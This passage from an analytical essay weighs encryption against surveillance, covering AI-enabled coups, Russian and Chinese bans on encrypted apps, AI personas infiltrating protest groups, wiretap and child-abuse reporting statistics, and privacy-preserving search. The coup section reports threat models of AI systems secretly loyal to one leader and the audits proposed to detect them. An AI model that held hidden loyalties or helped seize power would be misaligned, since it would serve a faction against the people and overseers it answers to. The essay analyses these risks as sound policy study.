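These studies support the general claim that surveillance helps rulers and discourages citizens. They support the case for encryption less strongly, because they show that a state can get these benefits without reading anyone's messages. Access to messages might add a lot to what cameras and databases provide, or very little. A researcher could investigate this by comparing political arrests in places where many people used WhatsApp with those in places where few did, before and after WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for everyone in 2016.

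### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply the same reasoning to much more than surveillance in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and enough refusals could defeat the attempt. AI that could fight, plan and administer would remove this obstacle. They identify three main dangers:

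- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI.

In this account, surveillance is a secondary factor that would help a leader weaken opponents and stay in power. The proposed remedies concern the AI systems themselves. For example, developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors would check them for secret loyalties, and several institutions would share access to the most powerful systems.

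Encryption would do little against a leader with an army of obedient drones, because such a leader could seize a parliament without reading anyone's messages. Rulers also need willing people for jobs other than reading messages, and encryption can't protect against the automation of those jobs. But machines can already read messages cheaply, so encryption may matter most in the years before anyone can automate an army, when a leader still needs to know which officers and officials would resist.

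### Who defends encryption on grounds of power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *Why I Support Privacy* (2025) that whoever has the information has the power, so no central body should control information. He expects AI to make central collection and analysis of data much more effective, and favours cryptographic tools that let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.

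In the speech *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2024), argues that whistleblowers, journalists and human rights workers under authoritarian governments depend on private communication, and that weakening encryption would greatly expand those governments' control. Whittaker also warns that a law in one country affects people elsewhere, because weakening a network in one place weakens it everywhere. A British law, for instance, could endanger the Belarusian government-in-exile.

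That last point is too strong as a general rule, since Apple withdrew its encrypted backups in Britain but kept them in other countries. The point is more convincing for messages that cross a border, because a Belarusian exile's chat with a British contact is only as private as the British contact's app.

Whittaker also criticises supporters of encryption in the 1990s for treating the government as the only threat to privacy and leaving companies free to collect whatever they liked. Companies then used encryption to protect payments, while most email stayed readable. They gathered far more data than a government could have collected itself, and they hand it over when the law requires. Whittaker's example is a mother in Nebraska who went to prison for two years after Meta gave the police her unencrypted messages with her daughter about an abortion.

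Whittaker concludes that encryption is a tool and should not be the goal. Someone who worries about concentrated power should therefore also ask what companies may collect and whether a few executives should decide who gets encryption. Whittaker and Buterin both lead projects that rely on cryptography, so they have an interest in the answer, but their arguments don't depend on that interest.

### Russia, China and bans on encrypted apps

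A government can ban encrypted messaging apps if it can't read the messages. China has blocked WhatsApp since 2017 and Signal since 2021, and most people there use WeChat, whose messages the company can read. Russia blocked Signal in 2024 and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. The next month, it began requiring every new phone sold there to come with Max, a state-backed messenger without end-to-end encryption. In February 2026, WhatsApp said Russia was trying to block it completely.

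Such a ban can work without being perfect, because a messaging app is useful only to people whose friends have it too. If 10% of people keep using a banned app and are spread evenly through the population, only 1% of pairs can use it to talk to each other. In the example country, the authorities could also identify many of those 5 million users and treat them as suspects, since network operators can often detect the software that people use to get round a block.

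Supporters of encryption can reply that a ban is at least public, so people who value their privacy can change how they communicate, and opposition parties, courts and newspapers can object. WhatsApp had about 100 million users in Russia, and all of them could tell that something had changed. A secret system for reading their messages would have given them no warning.

This is a good reply in a country where objections still have some effect. It is much weaker in Russia, where the government had jailed or exiled most of its leading opponents before it acted against WhatsApp. Encryption is most useful as a political safeguard before a government becomes strong enough to ban it with few consequences.

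### Informers that never sleep

Another objection is that a ruler doesn't need to read messages, because other kinds of surveillance work without breaking encryption. Metadata can reveal who organises a protest, and the Chinese results suggest that cameras and travel records are enough to increase arrests. Schneier and Cohn add that US immigration agents use mass surveillance against protesters, and that governments get most of this information through private companies.

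Metadata may identify 200 people who are in touch with an organiser, but it doesn't reveal which of them are having doubts, what they plan to do next or which police officer has been warning them. The content of their messages can reveal these details, which let a government break up a movement without arresting all 200.

A ruler can also read messages through informers, who receive them like any other group member. A state has to recruit and manage human informers, and they can change sides, as other human watchers can. AI may remove these drawbacks. In Ball's imagined crackdown, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas under the pretext of watching for foreign interference. The personas post for months to build a history, then join the Signal and Telegram groups where people organise protests.

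If 10,000 fake members each read 1,000 messages a day, the reading would cost $15 with the small model. Writing believable posts and maintaining the accounts would cost more, but still far less than paying 10,000 people.

Encryption cannot keep AI personas out of a group, but organisers can reduce the risk by admitting only people they have met and planning in smaller groups. This works fairly well for a dozen friends but badly for a movement that needs thousands of strangers to join. AI personas are therefore a serious threat to large protests, while private conversations between people who know each other remain much safer.

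### Plotters and officials use it too

Encryption also protects people who want to seize power. In December 2022, Brazilian soldiers plotting against Justice Alexandre de Moraes coordinated in a Signal group, using countries as code names. Police later recovered evidence from seized phones. In September 2025, the Supreme Court, on which Moraes sits, convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro and several allies of attempting a coup.

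The case supports both sides. Nobody could have read the group's messages by tapping the network while the plot was under way, and the plot might have succeeded. But investigators got the evidence they needed from the phones, without special access to Signal.

Plotters also have alternatives to encrypted messaging that protesters lack, because ten generals can meet in a private house and 10,000 protesters can't. A leader who already controls the intelligence services is also unlikely to have them monitor the leader's own plot. Mass access to messages would therefore probably help a president attempting a coup more than it would help anyone trying to stop one.

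Misconduct by officials is a more ordinary problem. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed imminent airstrikes on Yemen in a Signal group where some messages were set to disappear. The public learned of it only because the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic*. A watchdog group sued, arguing that the officials were breaking the law on keeping government records.

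A government can preserve its officials' messages without weakening anyone else's encryption, by requiring officials to do public business on official devices that save a copy of every message and punishing those who don't. The copies need protection too. In May 2025 a hacker broke into TeleMessage, which sold a modified version of Signal that archived messages, and obtained some customers' messages in readable form. Officials who are determined to hide something will still use their own phones. But access to everyone's messages would not solve that problem, because those officials would often control the access.

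### Courts, parliaments and elections

Legal and political institutions probably do more than encryption to stop a seizure of power. In South Korea, 190 members of parliament got into the building and voted down martial law less than three hours after the president declared it. Crowds had gathered outside, and many soldiers were reluctant to use force. The country's main messaging app, KakaoTalk, doesn't use end-to-end encryption by default, so widespread encryption can't explain the outcome.

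Encryption has not prevented slower declines in democracy either. WhatsApp gave about a billion people end-to-end encryption in 2016, and most indices of democracy have fallen since. The decline might have been worse without encryption, but nobody can identify a country whose democracy survived because of it.

Still, the institutions need some privacy to work. Opposition parties need to plan campaigns without the government reading their plans, journalists need sources, and judges need to discuss a case against the president among themselves. The South Korean president had no time to read his opponents' messages, but a leader who spent five years weakening the courts could read judges' messages and learn which of them were frightened and which had something to hide.

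Encryption therefore complements legal checks, and a legislator who has to choose between them should put the independence of courts and elections first. Legislators rarely have to choose, because keeping encryption that people already use requires no new institution.

### Whether encryption prevents a takeover or makes it costlier

Encryption can't prevent a takeover on its own, because a leader with loyal soldiers can win without reading anything. What it can do is remove the cheapest and quietest way of finding opponents. With everyone's plaintext, the example country's government could screen and check all their messages for $23,500 a day, and the public might never know. Without it, the government has to choose between options that cost more or attract attention:

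| Option | Main cost | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban encrypted apps | Public anger and disruption to business | Yes, at once |
| Hack everyone's phones | About $30 billion, or $500 million if AI makes exploits much cheaper | Almost certainly |
| Hack a few thousand chosen people | A few exploits | Perhaps not |
| Put AI personas in large groups | Small | Only if someone exposes them |
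| Rely on metadata, cameras and purchased records | Small | Perhaps not |
| Order companies to provide access | Legal disputes; little money | Not if the order is secret |

The first two options would expose almost everyone's private messages, and people would probably notice both. The next three are cheap and harder to notice, but they reveal less or reach fewer people. Encryption therefore protects the wider population, including the middle ranks of the army and civil service, better than it protects the best-known opponents.

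The last option is the exception, since it could be both comprehensive and secret. It is also the one a democratic government is most likely to create, for reasons unrelated to seizing power. A legislature might approve an access system to catch child abusers, with strict rules and judges to enforce them. If a later leader wanted to use the system against opponents, the public step of creating it would have happened years before, and the leader would only have to change or ignore the rules.

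## Weighing what investigators and public safety lose

Encryption hides evidence in a growing share of investigations, but nobody has published a reliable count of the crimes that go unsolved as a result. The loss is most serious when officers need to know what a suspect is saying now and can't get hold of a phone. AI doesn't help with messages the police can't read, though it makes the evidence they can read much more useful.

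### The case for access

Even after a judge has reviewed the evidence and authorized officers to read a suspect's messages, the company may reply that it can't open them. News From The States' *Warrant-proof encrypted devices hinder law enforcement*, an opinion piece, presents the FBI's argument that agents only want the rules they have long had for bank and telephone records. On this view, an app's designers have overruled a judge who already weighed the suspect's privacy.

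British police offer the best figures on what warrants produce. The National Crime Agency reported in an April 2024 press release that one stream of data from technology companies led to 327 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tonnes of hard drugs from January to March 2024. The data also revealed 29 previously unknown threats to life. The agency doesn't specify how much of the data was message content, or how many of the arrests police would have made from other evidence. But the threats to life are hard to dismiss, because police can't prevent a murder using a phone they seize afterwards.

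Encryption can also hide evidence after an attack. In July 2024, a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump and died at the scene. The FBI's director told Congress that agents had got into several of the gunman's devices but might never get into some of his accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI and privacy hawks clash over encryption after Trump assassination attempt*. Agents needed to know whether anyone had helped him, but because he was dead, no one could question him or order him to unlock an account.

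In a joint declaration that April, the European Police Chiefs argued that societies had never before tolerated places beyond the reach of the law. That isn't quite right, since people have always been able to talk privately in person and leave no record. But encrypted messaging also lets someone send pictures of child abuse to a thousand strangers abroad, which a private conversation never could.

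The declaration asks companies to preserve two abilities, which it describes as "quite different". One is to hand over a suspect's data in response to a lawful order. The other is to look for illegal activity across a whole platform, which requires software to check everyone's messages. A legislator can therefore accept the argument for the first and still reject the second.

### What the wiretap counts show

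American courts publish an annual count of wiretaps that encountered encryption. The table combines figures from U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the 2024 edition, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016).

| | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps that judges authorised | 4,148 | About 2,280 | 1,735 |
| Wiretaps that met encryption | 13 | 608 | 525 |
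| Of these, wiretaps with messages police couldn't decrypt | At least 4 | 533 | 486 |
| Share that met encryption | 0.3% | 27% | 30% |

In 2016 critics could fairly use these counts to argue that the FBI was exaggerating, but the share has since risen about a hundredfold and the counts no longer support that argument. The share may be higher than 30%, because prosecutors filed no report on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. Excluding those, it is 37%.

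The counts don't show how much evidence each wiretap lost to encryption. Officers may have heard hundreds of ordinary calls on a line that also carried a few encrypted messages. Judges authorised 24% fewer wiretaps in 2025 than the year before, but wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests, an increase of 3%. The figures also cover a narrow kind of work, because 83% of the applications involved drugs and none concerned stored messages or seized phones.

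Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, objected in 2015 that the count leaves out cases where agents expect a target to use encryption and so don't pursue a wiretap at all, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). The 58% fall in wiretaps since then fits this explanation, but it could have other causes. The courts attribute part of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog in 2024.

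The FBI's numbers have been less reliable. It told Congress that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year, then admitted in May 2018 that it had seriously overstated the total. It promised a corrected figure, but in July 2024 Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to the FBI on this issue, pointed out that the bureau still had not published one.

### What happened to reports of child abuse

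American companies that find child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Meta, historically the largest reporter, made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. Reports from all companies fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024.

Much of that fall happened because Meta had begun to bundle reports about the same viral image, NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress in *The World Wild Web* (Souras, 2025). Adjusted for this, the 2024 total was 29.2 million incidents, about 7 million fewer than the year before. Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer, and Souras called encryption the most probable cause. According to a court filing quoted by International Business Times UK, a Meta employee wrote on the day of the announcement, "There goes our CSER numbers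 next year," referring to the company's published enforcement figures.

Encryption probably explains most of Facebook's drop. But Google, X, Discord and Microsoft each reported at least 20% less in 2024 too, and NCMEC couldn't explain why. Between the first and second halves of the year, referrals about abuse material fell in 91 jurisdictions but rose in 88, according to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*.

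Europe shows more clearly how much reports depend on scanning. In December 2020, EU privacy law began to bar companies from voluntarily scanning messages, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse can't have fallen nearly that much, so the number of reports depends at least as much on how hard companies look as on how much abuse there is.

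The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many children are rescued. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) distinguishes between illegal incidents, those that companies detect, those they report and those that give police something new to act on. It finds that the published data are not detailed enough to judge the system's effect. In 2025, only 48% of the reported images and 28% of the videos were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The total number of reports rose to 21.3 million that year, but an earlier version of the NCMEC report attributes 1.1 million of them to Amazon's checks of AI training data, and those reports gave police no information about an offender or victim. Without them, the total would have fallen slightly.

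Even so, the loss could be large. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of the 2025 reports as urgent, or one in 400. If the 7 million missing incidents included urgent ones at the same rate, police would have lost about 17,000 urgent leads in a year. That estimate is rough, because the missing incidents may have included more duplicates than usual.

In April 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency estimated that it would lose 92% of its reports from Facebook and 85% of those from Instagram because of encryption. Yet in 2025 it received over 92,000 referrals from online platforms, 31% more than in the previous two years, according to its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026). By the agency's count, police were arresting about 800 suspects a month at the time of the forecast and 1,000 by May 2026. They safeguarded about 1,200 children a month at both times.

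This doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Instagram never encrypted messages by default, and a 2024 American law first required companies to report grooming, which added many referrals. Police might have made even more arrests if Messenger had stayed readable. But they clearly haven't run out of leads, and a country with more referrals than its officers can investigate might save more children by hiring officers than by collecting more reports.

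### How AI helps offenders and investigators

AI is making some of these crimes easier. The National Crime Agency expects offenders to use language models to deceive victims in languages the offenders don't speak, and to automate parts of fraud and hacking. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Such images also waste the time of investigators, who must work out whether the child in a picture is real.

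AI helps investigators most with material they already have. In 2024, one federal wiretap in Louisiana collected 2.1 million messages in 59 days, according to U.S. Courts. If each message is 15 tokens long, a person would need about 195 eight-hour days to read them all, while the small language model in the cost estimate could process them for about $3. A phone that holds five years of someone's sent and received chats might contain 146,000 messages. A detective would need 16 seven-hour days to read those, while the model could process them for 22 cents.

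A seized device can reveal a great deal, as in the case of a London IT worker who posed online as a teenage boy and coerced children into sexual acts. The FBI identified him as a contributor to an abuse forum it was investigating. British officers then seized two of his devices and found over 2,000 images and 204 sexual instructions he had translated into Russian and Polish. A court sentenced him to 25 years. The police didn't need to read anyone else's messages, and a model could now search such devices for unidentified victims in minutes.

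The improvement has limits, because some offenders set their messages to disappear and many never come to the attention of the police. The police also can't use better analysis to warn anyone about a murder if the plan exists only on phones they don't have.

### Going dark or a golden age

The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, warned in 2011 that investigators were "going dark", and its director, James Comey, made the phrase famous in 2014, as Monteiro recounts. In the best-known reply, also from 2011, the law professor Peter Swire and the researcher Kenesa Ahmad argued that investigators were living in a "golden age for surveillance", because phones record people's locations and contacts and companies keep databases on almost everything else. They thought any agency given the choice would prefer the powers and technology of 2011 to those of 1990, when it could tap nearly any call but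 suspects didn't carry tracking devices.

Defenders of surveillance sometimes support this view. Klein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, urged the Senate to keep Section 702 because it gathers information from digital networks "at very low cost, at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible". The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) likewise notes that technology has increased the amount of digital evidence, while strong encryption has made some of it inaccessible.

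Both descriptions can be true. Investigators as a whole have far more information than in 1990, but an officer may know from location data that two suspects met and still be unable to prove what they agreed to do. AI strengthens the case for the golden-age description because it lets police use records they once had no time to read, while the rising wiretap figures strengthen the case for the other.

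An audit could settle much of the dispute. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 serious cases at random and found that encryption had hidden evidence in 300. In 150 of these, police later got the messages from a seized phone or a backup. In another 110, other evidence was enough. Encryption would have blocked 40 cases, or 4% of the sample, though police encountered it in 30%. The sample should be drawn from crimes rather than warrants, so that it includes targets whom agents never tried to tap. Inspectors should also record delays, because evidence obtained a month late may not help police rescue a kidnapped child.

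Researchers could also compare how many abused children police identified through Messenger before and after encryption reached each group of users. If reports fell but the number of identified children did not, that would suggest that most of the lost reports were duplicates or dead ends.

### If one person could kill millions

The most far-reaching argument for surveillance concerns crimes that haven't happened yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed technologies, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials, he argues, a few people among billions would have used one.

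AI could teach ordinary people to make a pandemic virus. Bostrom argues that a society where they can do this might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this system, and warns that it could make totalitarian rule easier even if its builders never intended that.

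Many people would accept such a system if the only alternative really were mass death, but it would have to be almost perfect to prevent that. If one person in a million would use the weapon, the example country would have 50 such people. A system with a 99% chance of stopping each of them would still leave a 39% chance that at least one succeeded. At 99.9%, the chance would be 5%. No agency could show that its system was that good, because nobody can check predictions of attacks that don't happen.

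Reading messages would also be the wrong kind of surveillance, because someone who works alone in a garage may never write to anybody about the work. The devices Bostrom imagines watch what people do with their hands. Access to chats would help more against a group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the Japanese police already suspected the cult, so warrants against its members would have covered their chats.

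Controls closer to the weapon look better than mass surveillance. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, laboratories can keep track of dangerous materials, and AI developers can stop their models from helping people make weapons. These controls can fail too, particularly once anyone can download a capable enough model. The argument for mass surveillance would become much stronger if someone showed that a lone attacker could get around all of these controls and that surveillance would catch nearly every attempt.

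### Machines that watch and reveal almost nothing

Some researchers think surveillance need not expose much about anyone. A sniffer dog at an airport checks every suitcase for explosives and reveals nothing else about its contents. In the 2018 talk *The Future of Surveillance*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that cryptography and AI could make other searches similarly narrow.

Suppose the police want to know which phones were near all three of a robber's targets, and 50,000 phones were near each. Normally they would collect all three lists and learn where up to 150,000 people had been. In 2014 Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed a protocol that compares such lists in encrypted form and reveals only the phone numbers that appear on all of them.

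Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, including Garfinkel, generalised the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They divide the problem into five parts:

- Input privacy means that a system can process data without anyone seeing it.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to the data.
- Input verification lets people check that the data is genuine.
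- Output verification lets them check that the system performed the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance settles who can change these rules, for example by requiring several organisations to consent.

This is better than handing officers everyone's records, and it works well when the question is narrow and fixed. A system that uses a language model to read everyone's messages is a harder case, and an assessor can test it with three questions.

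The robbery search can be used to answer only one question, but a language model, like scanning on people's own devices, can be used to look for anything. The protection therefore depends on who sets the search terms. If the interior ministry sets them, the system protects people from curious officers but not from the ministry.

Trask and colleagues' flow governance could require a judge, a regulator and an opposition party to approve every new search. This is a strong safeguard as long as the three are independent, but a government that controlled all of them could approve any search it liked without tampering with the cryptography.

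To let outsiders verify the system's instructions, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of them and prove that the system used no others. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal what the instructions are, and publishing the instructions themselves would help offenders avoid detection, so the public would have to trust whoever had read them.

A small output can also be harmful. A privacy-preserving surveillance system could name 5,000 protest organisers while keeping every other fact about 50 million people secret, because it limits what officials learn by accident but not what they deliberately look for.

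### Choosing the least far-reaching means

Anyone who proposes new access should name the investigative need and explain why a narrower method won't meet it. The methods in the table are a starting point. They all need legal authority and enough staff, and the last column lists what police would still lose.

| What investigators need | Least far-reaching means | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
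| A suspect's contacts and movements | An order for that person's metadata | What they said |
| A suspect's past messages | A warrant to search a seized phone or a readable backup | Deleted messages and phones that police can't open |
| A suspect's current plans | A warrant to hack that person's phone, or an informer | Suspects whose phones resist hacking and whose groups admit no strangers |
| Warning of an imminent killing or kidnapping | Emergency requests for location and account data, then hacking of the suspect's phone | Threats that appear only in encrypted chats between people nobody suspects |
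| People present at several crime scenes | An encrypted comparison of phone records that reveals only the matches | Offenders who left their phones at home |
| Known images of child abuse | Fingerprint matching on public posts and on services without end-to-end encryption | Images in encrypted chats that no participant reports |
| Protection of children from grooming | Limits on contact from unknown adults, easy reporting, and nudity blocking on children's phones that alerts no one else | Children who evade the limits and tell nobody |
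| Unknown plotters in a whole population | Tips, public posts, and controls on weapons and their ingredients | Careful plotters who need nothing unusual |
| Prevention of AI-assisted mass killing | Safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders and laboratory security | Attackers who can get round all three |
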